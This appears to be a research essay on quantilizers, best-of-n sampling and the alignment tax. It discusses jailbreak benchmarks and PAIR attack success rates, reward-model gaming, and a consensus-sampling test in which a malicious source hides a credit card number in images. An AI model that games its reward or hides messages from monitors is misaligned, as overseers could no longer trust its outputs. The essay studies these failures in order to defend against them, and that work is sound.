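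A quantilizer's protection comes entirely from the difficulty of reaching answers that the base model almost never gives, although in mathematics that difficulty is a limitation. Fine-tuning on winning samples keeps some of the difficulty, because a rare answer is unlikely to appear among the training examples, while exploration in reinforcement learning removes it. This is a reason to expect fewer strange outputs from imitating winning samples than from reinforcement learning, but copying errors can still make a rare answer more likely even if no training example contains it.

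The experiments measured average accuracy on ordinary questions. The answer-time tests used 256 questions for most tasks, and even 256 harmless answers in a row would rule out only failure rates above about 1.2%.

### Safety training and best-of-8

Developers also distill safety behavior from one model into another. In deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, a reasoning model answers harmless and harmful requests with the relevant safety policy in its prompt. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and train a model on the reasoning and answers. The trained model learns to apply the policy without reading it, which saves the computation of processing a long policy with every query.

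Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested how well this works when a stronger model teaches a weaker one. They paired seven teachers with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters with six students with 0.5 to 14 billion, for 42 combinations. The prompts came from STAR-41K, a set of labeled requests covering subjects such as violence, self-harm and privacy violations. A safety classifier, Llama-3-Guard-8B, filtered the teachers' answers before training.

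Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but they did not reliably produce safer students. A further round of reinforcement learning didn't remove this gap. The students also failed inconsistently. Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight answers to each harmful request, and many requests that had got an unsafe answer on a single try got safe answers more than half the time.

That suggested using best-of-8 at answer time, if there was a score that could separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Unsafe answers stayed closer to what the student would have written before its safety training. The main method runs each of the eight answers through both the original model and the trained student, compares their internal activations at the last token, and returns the answer for which the activations differ most.

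The table shows the average change in how often attacks succeeded, relative to a single draw from the same student. A minus sign means fewer attacks succeeded. DAN, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT are collections of prompts designed to get harmful answers.

| How the system chose among eight answers | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +1.5% | −0.3% | +2.6% |
| By perplexity (how predictable the text is to the model) | +26.2% | +31.8% | +8.0% |
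| By self-certainty (how confident the model is) | +46.2% | +75.5% | +87.2% |
| By KL divergence from the original model's token probabilities | −19.1% | −17.0% | −31.9% |
| By difference in internal activations | −28.2% | −31.3% | −35.4% |
| By self-certainty, after reinforcement learning | +54.2% | +93.5% | +146.4% |
| By difference in internal activations, after reinforcement learning | −21.9% | −35.3% | −48.0% |

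Choosing by internal activations prevented between a fifth and a half of the successful attacks. A student that failed on 20% of StrongREJECT prompts after fine-tuning would fail on about 13% with best-of-8. The method also lowered scores on GSM8K by 7.6% and on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 11.4%. Pathmanathan and Huang call this loss minimal, but it seems larger than that. After reinforcement learning, the losses were 5.3% and 9.7%.

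A perfect selector would prevent almost every failure on a request that the student answers unsafely 40% of the time, because all eight draws would be unsafe only 0.07% of the time. So either the activations are a weak signal, or many of the remaining failures involve requests that the student nearly always answers unsafely.

A bad selector made models less safe. Huang and colleagues improved mathematics scores by choosing the answers to which a model assigned the highest probability. This also worked when they averaged the log-probability over the length of the answer, which is nearly the same as choosing by perplexity. On the safety tests, however, choosing by perplexity made attacks more successful. Choosing by self-certainty was worse, and after reinforcement learning it multiplied the attack success rate on StrongREJECT by almost 2.5. The cap on the density ratio still limits the damage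 from a bad score to a factor of eight, whereas training on the same score would have no such limit.

The study also complicates the choice of base distribution. A quantilizer stays close to a model that its developers trust, but here the original student was the source of the danger, and the best selection rule favored answers unlike its own. Anyone building a quantilizer from such a system would first have to judge the safety of the safety-trained student, then use that model as the base distribution.

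Repeated sampling helped much less against an attacker who adapts. Pathmanathan and Huang tried up to eight rounds of PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it works. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against two students.

| Student | Ordinary instruction tuning | Deliberative alignment, one draw | Deliberative alignment, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
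| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 88% | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 68% | 18% | 18% |

Training accounts for nearly all of the improvement here. For the Qwen model, it cut successful attacks by almost three-quarters without extra sampling, while drawing eight answers added nothing. Anyone arguing for repeated sampling at every query needs to address this result, although it comes from only two student models and a subset of one benchmark.

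These tests measure harmful outputs, so they are closer to the quantilizer's purpose than mathematics scores are. But the attacks often succeeded because the prompts were designed to make the model fail. The results are averages over hostile requests, and they don't show whether training made some very rare and much worse answer more likely.

### Proxy gaming under sampling and under training

To compare how much sampling and training exploit a flawed score, researchers need to use the same score for both and judge the results by a separate measure. The WebGPT experiments did this with human raters, who preferred best-of-64 to reinforcement learning. Neither those experiments nor the 2022 comparison by Gao and colleagues tested a model trained to copy best-of-n.

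Most later work on such copies lacks an independent judge. Sessa and colleagues found that BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm did at any of four penalty strengths, but they measured this with the same reward that both methods were trained on. They also report that Gemma 1.1, which they trained with BOND, beat a Mistral model of similar size on safety and on following instructions, but the two models come from different companies and differ in many ways besides the use of BOND.

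Gui and colleagues used the same reward model to rank the training answers and to decide which answers won. They treated it as the true preference, which is a sensible way to study copying error alone, but it means that an answer that exploited a flaw in the reward model would count as a win.

Pathmanathan and Huang have the same problem with Llama-3-Guard-8B. It filtered the training data, supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, and judged whether attacks had succeeded. If reinforcement learning taught a student to write harmful answers that the classifier doesn't recognize, the student would appear safer than it is.

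Huang and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison. They scored answers by the model's own log-probability and judged the results by whether the answers were correct. With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on GSM8k questions, best-of-n did worse as n increased. Short answers have higher probabilities, so the procedure selected answers that skipped the reasoning needed to solve the problem.

The cap on the density ratio gives little protection against a flaw this common. If one in twenty of the base model's answers is too short and these always get the highest scores, best-of-50 will return one of them 92% of the time. Huang and colleagues trained copies only where best-of-n had worked well, so it is unknown whether a trained copy would have exploited the preference for short answers more or less than the sampler did.

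In three games, Carey compared trained copies of selected human play with reinforcement learning on the same flawed score, and measured the true score separately. Reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three games, and the copies did better on the true score each time. Together with the WebGPT result, this suggests that the training method matters a great deal, and that imitating high-scoring examples is less prone to gaming than maximizing the score. The evidence is thin, though, because the copies in two of the games were tiny networks and the demonstrations came from people who mostly played as intended.

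### What filtered training data lets through

Training on selected outputs can also pass on faults that the selection doesn't check for. Pathmanathan and Huang filtered their training examples only for safety. When the smallest teacher, with 1.5 billion parameters, taught the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student, the student's scores on general tests fell by 48% to 57%. The examples had passed the filter but came from a much weaker reasoner, and the student became worse at reasoning. Meta's trouble with rhyming in Llama 2 was a milder case of the same problem.

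The filter removed the answers it classified as harmful, but the students were still not reliably safe. Pathmanathan and Huang trace the remaining unsafe answers to the student's original model rather than to the teacher. On ordinary instruction-tuned models, their selection method changed attack success by at most 2.3%. They conclude that the inconsistency may be a by-product of teaching a model to reason.

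Their use of LoRA may have contributed. This form of fine-tuning saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones, which could preserve more of the original behavior than full fine-tuning would. Huang and colleagues also used LoRA, so neither study shows how completely a large developer could replace a model's original behavior.

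## Cheaper ways to keep a sampling step at deployment

Best-of-n caps the density ratio as long as the system returns one of n independent draws from the base distribution P. The cap holds however the system picks that draw, even if it never finishes writing the others, so a developer can save a good deal of computation.

### Dropping weak candidates early

The method in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) starts a batch of answers in parallel, scores them with the reward model while they are still incomplete, and stops generating the low-scoring ones. It relies on the correlation between an unfinished answer's score and its final score. If the system starts 16 answers and drops half of the remaining answers after each quarter of the length, it generates 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5 answers' worth of tokens instead of 16, but does some extra scoring. The paper reports substantial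 speedups over ordinary best-of-n.

The cap in this example is still 16, because the dropped answers would have been ordinary draws from P if the system had finished them, and it still returns one of the 16. A reward model that misjudges unfinished answers leads to worse choices, but it can't raise the cap. The correlation between early and final scores probably varies by prompt, so the paper suggests adapting the rejection rate to the prompt. It also suggests using reward models trained to predict the final score from a partial answer.

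*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) describes a related method, ST-BoN, which keeps the answer whose early internal activations agree most with those of the others. The cap of n also applies to ST-BoN.

The cap no longer holds if the system writes new continuations for the samples it keeps. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) describes a method called QAlign that does this. At each step, the system picks a random point in the current answer and has the unmodified base model write a new ending from there. It then keeps the new version with a probability that depends mainly on the change in reward. Every token comes from the base model, but the effects of selecting partway through an answer compound, as they do when a quantilizer chooses each step of a task separately.

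Suppose a harmful answer has two halves, each with a 1% chance under P, so P gives the whole answer once in 10,000 times. Best-of-20 can return it at most 0.2% of the time. A simpler system than QAlign might draw 20 first halves, keep the highest-scoring one, then draw 20 second halves to follow it and again keep the highest-scoring one. If the reward model scores the harmful halves highest, this system returns the harmful answer 3.3% of the time, 332 times its rate under P, while generating no more tokens than best-of-20.

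QAlign's advantage is that it approaches a fixed target distribution as computation increases, whereas best-of-n keeps moving towards higher scores. Faria and Smith found that best-of-n got worse with enough computation, while QAlign did not. But QAlign has the same target distribution as ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, so a large reward-model error can multiply an answer's odds by thousands.

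### Stopping once an answer is good enough

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, so they can rank answers without being able to tell whether the best one is acceptable. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) let the people comparing answers reject all of them. A reward model trained on these choices gives positive scores to answers that people would accept for that prompt and negative scores to the rest. At deployment, the system draws small batches of answers until the best one clears a threshold or the system reaches its limit.

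In tests based on IMDB film reviews, a threshold chosen for speed made generation more than 22% faster on average. With a threshold chosen for reliability, the system sent 70% fewer unacceptable answers than with ordinary best-of-n. If no answer meets the threshold, the system can refuse or pass the query to a person. Ordinary best-of-n always sends an answer, and its unacceptable answers more than doubled as n rose from 1 to 32.

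Stopping early also tightens the cap on the density ratio. Let m be the average number of draws for a given prompt. If the decision to continue depends only on the draws already made, then by Wald's identity an answer y turns up m·P(y) times on average. The system can't return y more often than y turns up, so the density ratio is at most m. If the system can draw up to 32 answers but averages six on some prompt, the cap for that prompt is six.

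The most efficient version draws one answer at a time. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) compares such a method with drawing a fixed number of answers. The method saved about 10% at a moderate quality target and about 30% near the top, but the saving shrank as the target approached the maximum.

Users would have to wait much longer, though. Jacobson and colleagues argue that it is rarely worth doubling the waiting time to halve the computation, and they limit their own system to two batches. After the first batch, the system estimates the percentile u of the best answer among all the answers the model might give to that prompt. The percentile that N further draws would add, on average, is

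(1 − u) − (1 − u^(N+1))/(N + 1).

For N = 8, the expected gain from a second batch is 0.39 if the best answer so far is average and 0.03 if it is at the 90th percentile. The system draws a second batch only if the gain exceeds the sum of a penalty for the extra answers and a penalty for the extra wait. It predicts the wait from how long the first batch took, so it stops sooner on a busy server, where batches take longer.

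In simulations, this method matched best-of-n's reward with less computation and waiting combined. But the simulations gave the system the exact expected wait for the second batch, which a real system would have to estimate. Jacobson and colleagues also assume that few of the server's other requests use the method.

Not every adaptive method reduces sampling much. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) sets a separate sampling budget for each mathematics problem. In two of its comparisons, the method averaged 7.88 and 7.69 draws, less than 4% below a fixed eight. Its accuracy was 71.5% in one comparison and 46.4% in the other, against 50.3% and 30.6% for a rival that used three draws. Much of that advantage could come from drawing more samples and choosing among them better, rather than from adapting the budget.

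### Hard queries and dangerous queries

These adaptive methods take extra draws where they are predicted to improve the score, usually on hard questions. A dangerous question may not be hard, and each extra draw on a dangerous question raises the cap. To protect users, a developer would do better to let the trained policy answer ordinary queries and use a small, fixed number of draws from P for dangerous ones. By the earlier estimate, using best-of-16 for one query in a thousand adds only 1.5% to computation.

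The bound then holds only for the queries that the system recognizes as dangerous. Suppose it recognizes 95% of dangerous queries. If P causes a catastrophe on one in a million dangerous queries, best-of-16 causes at most 16 per million. If the trained policy causes one on 1% of the dangerous queries it handles, the 5% that the system misses add 500 per million. The overall rate is much lower than the 10,000 per million that the trained policy would cause alone, but nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the missed queries.

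A developer can also change the score without affecting the cap. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) ranks answers by reward minus λ times the harm predicted by a separate model. The method sets λ on a small set of prompts so that average predicted harm stays within a chosen limit. Used with best-of-n, it came close to the results of fine-tuning for safety. Making the limit stricter only requires recalibrating λ, which takes much less compute than retraining. Unlike the cap of n, however, the limit doesn't cover harm that the second model fails to recognize.

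### Checking the trained policy against the base model

A trained policy π needs only one draw, and a developer who has kept the base model can check that draw before sending it. The following procedure is a derivation that does not seem to appear in the literature in this form:

1. Draw an answer y from π.
2. Compute its probability under both models, P(y) and π(y).
3. Send y with probability min(1, βP(y)/π(y)), where β is a limit that the developer chooses.
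4. If the answer fails, draw one answer from P and send that without a check.

Step 3 sends any particular answer y with probability min(π(y), βP(y)), which is at most βP(y). If r is the overall rate of rejection, step 4 sends y with probability r·P(y). The final distribution D therefore satisfies

D(y) ≤ (β + r)P(y) ≤ (β + 1)P(y).

With β = 10, no answer is more than 11 times as likely as under P. The procedure needs at most two generations and one pass of the base model over the finished answer. If a badly trained policy would cause a catastrophe 1% of the time and P would cause one once in a million times, the check reduces the rate to at most 11 in a million.

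A close copy of a quantilizer would rarely fail the check. An exact copy of a 0.1-quantilizer would always pass at β = 10, because its ratio never exceeds 10, so only copying errors cause rejections. If the copying error is 0.01 nats, the rejection rate is at most √(0.01/2), or about 7%. By the earlier calculation, an error of that size could multiply the catastrophe rate by thousands. The check would again limit that factor to about 10, using little more compute than a single answer.

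The acceptance step comes from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), which compares a model with one or more "safe" models, each trained without access to certain copyrighted works. An output y is accepted with probability min(1, 2^k·q(y)/p(y)), where p is the model being checked, q is the safe model that gives y the lowest probability, and k sets how far p(y) can exceed q(y) before y may be rejected. If y is rejected, the system samples from p again until an output is accepted.

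Drawing again preserves more of the trained model's quality than falling back on P, but it weakens the guarantee when rejections are common. If a share ν of outputs passes, the cap is 2^k/ν and the system needs 1/ν draws on average. With 2^k = 10 and half of the outputs passing, the cap is 20, compared with 10.5 for falling back on P. If only one output in a thousand passes, redrawing takes a thousand draws on average and has a cap of 10,000. Falling back on P still takes at most two draws and has a cap below 11, but nearly all the answers are then ordinary draws from the base model.

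The check also requires the developer to run two models. Similarly, Faria and Smith note that QAlign's acceptance rule, which needs no token probabilities, would need two sets of them if a different model proposed the answers. In Epoch AI's example of a full rack, generating a 1,000-token answer to an 8,000-token prompt takes 1.5 milliseconds. By the same figures, having a base model of the same size read the prompt and answer adds about 1.1 milliseconds, bringing the total to about 1.75 times the original. Best-of-10 with a shared prompt would take 6 milliseconds, or four times the original.

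Loading both sets of weights also takes more memory, which leaves less room for other users' caches. A developer who trained the policy with LoRA could avoid most of this extra memory use, since the two models would share all but a small set of weights. As with best-of-n, users would also have to wait for the complete answer.

### Why long outputs fail the check

The check works poorly when a trained policy differs slightly from P at every token, because the log density ratios add up. A drift of 0.01 nats per token is barely noticeable in one sentence, but over 5,000 tokens it adds up to 50 nats, or a density ratio of about 5 × 10^21. The table shows how many answers would pass with β = 10 if each answer's log ratio were the sum of many small, independent shifts, and therefore roughly normal with a variance of twice its mean.

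| Answer length | Average log ratio | Typical density ratio | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1 nat | 2.7 | 92% |
| 300 tokens | 3 nats | 20 | 54% |
| 1,000 tokens | 10 nats | 22,000 | 7% |
| 5,000 tokens | 50 nats | 5 × 10^21 | About 2 in a million |

A reasoning model with this much drift would almost always fall back on its base model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero would then lose nearly all of what reinforcement learning added to its mathematics score. Redrawing until an answer passed would take more than half a million attempts, and raising β enough to accept half of the answers would leave a cap of about 5 × 10^21.

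An exact copy of best-of-16 would pass the check at β = 16, however long its answers were. But real training also changes a model's tone, formatting and habits of reasoning, and the check can't distinguish those changes from dangerous ones. A developer could reduce the drift by choosing a later training checkpoint as P, but would then have to judge that checkpoint safe.

The copyright researchers measured a related quantity. They trained two 350-million-parameter language models on separate parts of the same dataset, then combined them into one that stayed close to both. The exponent k in their bound averaged 0.228 per token. At that average, the cap for a 1,000-token text would be 2^228.

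For copyright, such a cap can still be useful. The estimated chance of writing a particular passage by accident falls by a factor of about 2^3.2 with each token, so for a long passage it remains negligible even when multiplied by 2^228. A harmful instruction is different because a model can phrase it in many ways, and their total probability needn't fall as the answer gets longer. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) applies the same inequality to all outputs substantially similar to a protected work. The bound is then useful only if the safe model almost never produces any of them.

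A reasoning model raises a further problem when the user can see only the final answer. Safety then depends on the total probability of that answer across all the reasoning traces that could lead to it, and there are an enormous number of these to add up. The copyright paper described the same problem for image generators, which produce a picture through many intermediate steps. It was written in 2023, before models had hidden reasoning, and noted that the problem didn't arise for language models because the whole text was the output. A bound on the whole trace also bounds the final answer, but it may be far looser than necessary.

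One of the paper's experiments suggests a weaker use for the check. The researchers added many copies of two images to an image generator's training data, and the generator learned to reproduce them. They then rejected any output whose ratio exceeded 2^500. This removed only 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 images from the filtered model copied the originals. Such a high limit still caught the copies because their ratios were far larger than those of the other images.

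A developer could likewise set β just above the usual range for answers of a given length, but a dangerous sentence could easily go unnoticed. Making a one-in-a-million action certain adds only about 14 nats to the log ratio, and ordinary variation for the 5,000-token answers in the table has a standard deviation of 10 nats.

### Setting the limit from data

Choosing β is difficult because few developers know what density ratio they can tolerate. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, let the user state an acceptable rate of harm α and work out β from recorded behavior. They start with a safe policy whose rate of harm is already at most α, and a second policy that someone has optimized for performance. Their combined policy is proportional to

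min(π(y), βP(y)),

where P is the safe policy. A small β keeps the combined policy close to P, and a large one lets it behave like π.

The method sets β using actions the safe policy has already taken and a record of which ones did harm. It weights each action by how much more or less likely the combined policy is to take it than the safe policy is. Starting from the smallest β, it computes the weighted rate of harm and adds a margin, calculated by assuming that the next, unseen action is harmful and has the largest plausible weight. It increases β until the total exceeds α, then uses the previous value.

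Suppose the safe policy has given 1,000 answers, ten of them harmful, and the user accepts a rate of 5%. At some value of β, the harmful answers each get a weight of 3 and the others 0.98. With a margin of 3 for the next answer, the estimate is (30 + 3)/1,003, or 3.3%, so the method tries a larger β. At that value, the weights are 6 and 0.95 and the estimate is 66/1,007, or 6.6%, so the method goes back to the first value.

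To sample from the combined policy, the system proposes answers from π when β is large and from P when β is small, and draws another after each rejection. Developers can use the same two policies for users with different tolerances without retraining.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected rate of harm is at most α plus a term that depends on how much the chosen β would change if one recorded example were different. The theorem uses exact weights, which take too much computation in practice, so the experiments use approximations.

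In one of the method's two main tests, a system chose which examples to learn from in three tabular datasets. The method kept violations of an artificial constraint at the target of 20%. Prediction error still fell as the system learned, and in some cases it was lower than without the constraint.

The second setting used a language model with 14 million parameters to write sequences of 32 tokens, as a stand-in for designing biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of the sequences soon became infeasible. Moderate control, with tolerances above 60%, kept that share lower and slightly improved the results, probably because the system wasted fewer attempts. These tolerances are far too loose where failures could cause serious harm, and sequences of 32 tokens are too short to test how well the method works on long outputs. A third experiment used a related method to filter false claims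 out of finished answers to medical questions, and did not limit a policy's density ratio.

Choosing β this way requires recognizing harm in the records, which the quantilizer's bound does not. The guarantee is also an average over prompts, so it allows frequent harm on a rare kind of prompt. Very low tolerances also require a lot of data. Certifying a harm rate of one in 100,000 when the largest weight is about 10 takes about a million recorded answers, even if all are harmless, because with fewer answers the margin for the next one would by itself exceed α.

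Clipping provides a second guarantee that doesn't depend on recognizing harm. The combined policy's density ratio is at most β/ν, where ν is the share of π's proposals that pass. A developer could report this bound along with the measured rate of harm, although the bound may be too large to be useful for long outputs.

### Several models, some of them safe

All of these procedures need a base distribution that the developers trust. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) relax this requirement by assuming that at least s of k models are safe, without anyone needing to know which ones. Their main concern is harm that inspection can't detect, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture.

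In each round, the algorithm picks one of the k models at random, draws an answer from it, and computes that answer's probability under all k models. It accepts the answer with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities)/(average of all k probabilities).

If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

With three models and s = 2, suppose the models give an answer probabilities of 1 × 10^−20, 2 × 10^−20 and 3 × 10^−20. The two smallest average 1.5 × 10^−20 and all three average 2 × 10^−20, so the algorithm accepts the answer 75% of the time. If a malicious model gave a prepared answer a probability of one in 100,000 while the other two each gave it 10^−20, the algorithm would accept it only about three times in 10^15.

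For any set of unsafe outputs, the algorithm's chance of producing one is at most R times the average chance under the s safest models. In a single round, the probability of returning a given answer is the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it, which can't exceed the average over the s safest models. Running R rounds multiplies this probability by at most R. The factor R plays the same role as the quantilizer's 1/q, but the bound is relative to safe models that the developer hasn't identified.

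A smaller R makes the algorithm safer but more likely to abstain. How often it abstains also depends on the overlap between the safe models, which is the sum, over all answers, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives that answer. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the algorithm abstains at most 0.9^R of the time, or 35% at R = 10.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on image generation with 30 prompts. Two sources were ordinary samples from one image model, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none, and its abstention rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. They call the experiment a sanity check. The two safe sources had identical distributions, the best possible case for overlap, and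 zero failures in 30 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%.

Separately trained language models may overlap very little on long answers. If two models agreed on 99% of the probability at every token, their overlap over 1,000 tokens could be as low as 0.004%, and the algorithm would nearly always abstain. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the algorithm suits short or tightly specified outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas. It also offers little protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

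A developer could use consensus sampling, which doesn't try to pick good answers, to supply the candidates for best-of-n. The two limits would multiply, so choosing the best of ten candidates with R = 5 would carry at most 50 times the average risk of the safe models. Each round of consensus sampling takes a generation and a scoring pass by every other model, so this would use more compute than drawing ten answers from a single trusted model.

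### Training a model to be sampled

A developer can also reduce the number of draws by training the model for best-of-n. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train a model for the quality of the answer that best-of-n selects, whereas ordinary fine-tuning aims to improve each answer. This rewards varied attempts, because repeating the same mistake across draws doesn't improve the selected answer.

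For problems with right and wrong answers, one of their methods weights each right answer by

N·p^(N−1)/(1 − p^N),

where p is the model's chance of getting the problem wrong in one attempt. With N = 32, the weight is about 8 for a problem that the model gets wrong 95% of the time and almost zero for one that it gets wrong half the time. Thirty-two attempts at the easier problem will almost certainly include a right answer already, so training concentrates on the harder one.

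This approach raised the best-of-32 accuracy of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the MATH benchmark from 26.8% to 30.8%, and raised the share of problems with at least one right answer among 32 attempts from 60% to 67%. The trained model should therefore match the original's best-of-32 accuracy with fewer draws, but we can't tell from these figures how many fewer.

This training replaces the base distribution. Best-of-n sampling makes no answer more than n times as likely as it is under the new model, but nothing limits how much more likely an answer can become than it was under the original P. Chow and colleagues report that their models learn to mix their best responses with more diverse ones. That helps with mathematics, but it may also make the model produce answers that a cautious base model would almost never give. Developers would have to assess the new model's safety from scratch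 or check each of its draws against P. With β = 4 and four draws, that check would cap the density ratio at 20, but only for outputs short enough to pass reasonably often.

Improving the scorer would leave P unchanged and may raise accuracy more than the extra training did. Before that training, Gemma's 32 attempts included a right answer for 60% of the problems, but best-of-32 chose a right answer for only 26.8%. A perfect scorer would therefore have added 33 percentage points, compared with 4 from the training.

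## Whether competition removes safety steps that cost inference compute

Every procedure that keeps a quantilizer's guarantee uses more compute per query than a trained policy that answers in one draw. Best-of-10 uses up to ten times as much, and checking each answer against the base model uses about 1.75 times as much in the earlier example. Several AI safety researchers have argued that a developer who accepts this kind of expense will lose customers to one who doesn't, so the safer procedure will disappear even if everyone would be better off with it.

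### The alignment tax

In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that safety methods should be competitive, meaning that they add very little overhead compared with the best system anyone could build without them. Developers can easily avoid building an unsafe AI system, he writes, for example by building a spreadsheet instead, so the question is how much they have to sacrifice. No developer can safely adopt an uncompetitive method alone, because the most efficient systems will then come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Regulation could help within one country, but a country that held back its own industry might fall behind a less careful one.

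Christiano expects society to spend some resources on safety, but he thinks coordination gets harder as the expense grows. He proposes that the share of resources going to alignment research and extra running costs should shrink towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. Best-of-10 fails this test because it discards nine out of ten answers however powerful the model is. A monitor of fixed size could pass if it can still judge a much larger model's answers, because its share of the running costs falls as the monitored model grows.

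One of his suggestions for reliability is to act only when many models agree on an answer, which resembles consensus sampling. He thinks developers will probably have to amortize this to stay competitive, by representing the group of models implicitly instead of running each one on every query. A single network trained to imitate the group's consensus would have the same problem as a trained copy of a quantilizer.

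Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, use "alignment tax" more narrowly, to mean the ability a model loses when its developers make it safer. They placed 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before the user's input. On Python programming tests, this prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it lowered scores slightly at every size. They concluded that the prompt reduced large models' abilities hardly at all, and warned that stronger interventions might reduce them more.

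Their paper also describes an early case of developers moving a safety step into training to save computation. The prompt was 4,600 words long, more than half of what the models could read at once, and unless the processed prompt was cached, a model had to process it again for every conversation. So Askell and colleagues trained a copy to behave without the prompt as the original did with it. They minimized the forward KL divergence, as fine-tuning on best-of-n winners does. The copy matched the prompted original on many tests, though not all, and human raters preferred the original about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence of a slight loss. Caching would have saved most of the computation without changing the model.

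Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. An approach is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead, and performance competitive if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Best-of-n is training competitive because it needs no extra training. Its performance competitiveness depends on how much its running cost matters for a given job, though Hubinger's definition does not mention running costs.

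*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) treats cost separately from performance and from how soon a system is ready. By these measures, a sampler is early and capable but expensive. Its expense would hurt it most in a future Kokotajlo imagines where billions of AI agents gradually take over the economy and the designs with the best combination of cost and performance win. Cost matters less in a short race to be first, or in a struggle between powerful factions that need the best strategic advice. Kokotajlo adds that if cutting corners gains a competitor very little, only extremely intense competition would punish those who are careful. Replacing best-of-10 sampling with a trained policy saves up to 90% of the inference cost, so even moderate competition could punish developers who keep the sampler.

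### Putting a number on the tax

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, separates performance taxes from development taxes, such as staff and human feedback, and time-to-deployment taxes, which are delays before release. A performance tax is the extra inference compute, as a percentage, that a safer model needs to perform as well as a less safe one. The tax is 100% if the safer model always needs best-of-2, and 900% if it always needs best-of-10. Leike counts best-of-4 on a tenth of all tasks as a 40% tax, but only three of the four draws are extra, so by the standard of his best-of-2 example it should be 30%.

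Leike thinks that even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market because API customers can easily switch models. He mentions OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety limits than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The rivals spread more widely, though he notes that the products also differed in other ways.

A safety measure can also have a negative tax, meaning that it makes the model more useful. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions, and people preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3 even when the InstructGPT model had less than a hundredth as many parameters. Developers could adopt that training without any special concern for safety, because customers could see the improvement. Customers can also see the improvement from best-of-n, but a model trained to copy best-of-n well gives them much the same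 improvement with one sample. Only the sampler limits rare outputs, and customers can't see that limit.

### When a buyer should pay for the sampler

The argument that developers who use the sampler will lose to rivals depends on three assumptions: buyers can't see the extra safety, rivals have a cheaper substitute, and no rule binds everyone. These assumptions are worth checking, because the sampler can be well worth its price to a buyer who knows what it prevents.

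Suppose an answer costs one cent from the trained policy and ten cents from best-of-10 sampling. The trained policy causes a serious failure once in 10,000 answers, and the sampler once in 100,000. Over 100,000 answers, the sampler costs $9,000 more and avoids nine failures, so it is worth the extra money if a failure costs the buyer more than $1,000. A company whose AI agent has access to its accounts might easily lose that much from one bad action.

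A buyer who sends the trained policy 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of seeing no failure, compared with 99% for the sampler. Most customers therefore won't notice the difference from experience, and a seller of the trained policy can sincerely claim that its product has never caused trouble. If a failure mainly harms other people, as a dangerous answer about weapons would, the buyer has little financial reason to pay for the sampler even if they know both failure rates.

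The seller of the trained policy can also reasonably respond by testing it, which can cost far less than drawing ten answers for every customer. The buyer's only reason to pay for the nine extra answers is then that tests can miss some failures.

### Customers who pay for parallel attempts

People pay many times the ordinary price for more inference when it gives them better answers. OpenAI sells this in its Pro tiers, Google in Deep Think and xAI in Heavy, all of which make several parallel attempts at a question. GovAI's October 2025 report notes that OpenAI charged ten times more for access to the version of its models that used the most inference compute. Ten is also the cost ratio for a 0.1-quantilizer. But a tenfold price doesn't imply a tenfold cost, and the price shows that some customers will pay, but not how many.

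A commenter on the forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argued in January 2025 that few users need to spend exponentially more money for marginally better answers. The commenter was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro, a more computation-heavy version of its first reasoning model, and thought the computation might be more valuable for producing training data. When a long search reaches the right answer, the developer can remove the dead ends and train the next model on what remains. A model that is 1,000 times too expensive to serve could thus lead to a successor that is 100 times too expensive, then ten times, and eventually to one that is cheaper than today's.

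If this is right, the main competitive threat to the sampler is the same company's next model. The comment also cites the price of DeepSeek's R1, about a twentieth of o1's, as a sign of how much costs could be cut. But OpenAI was still selling an expensive tier nine months later. Falling costs and an expensive tier can coexist if each new model finds without a search what the last one needed a search to find, while a minority of customers keep paying for a search on top of the newest model.

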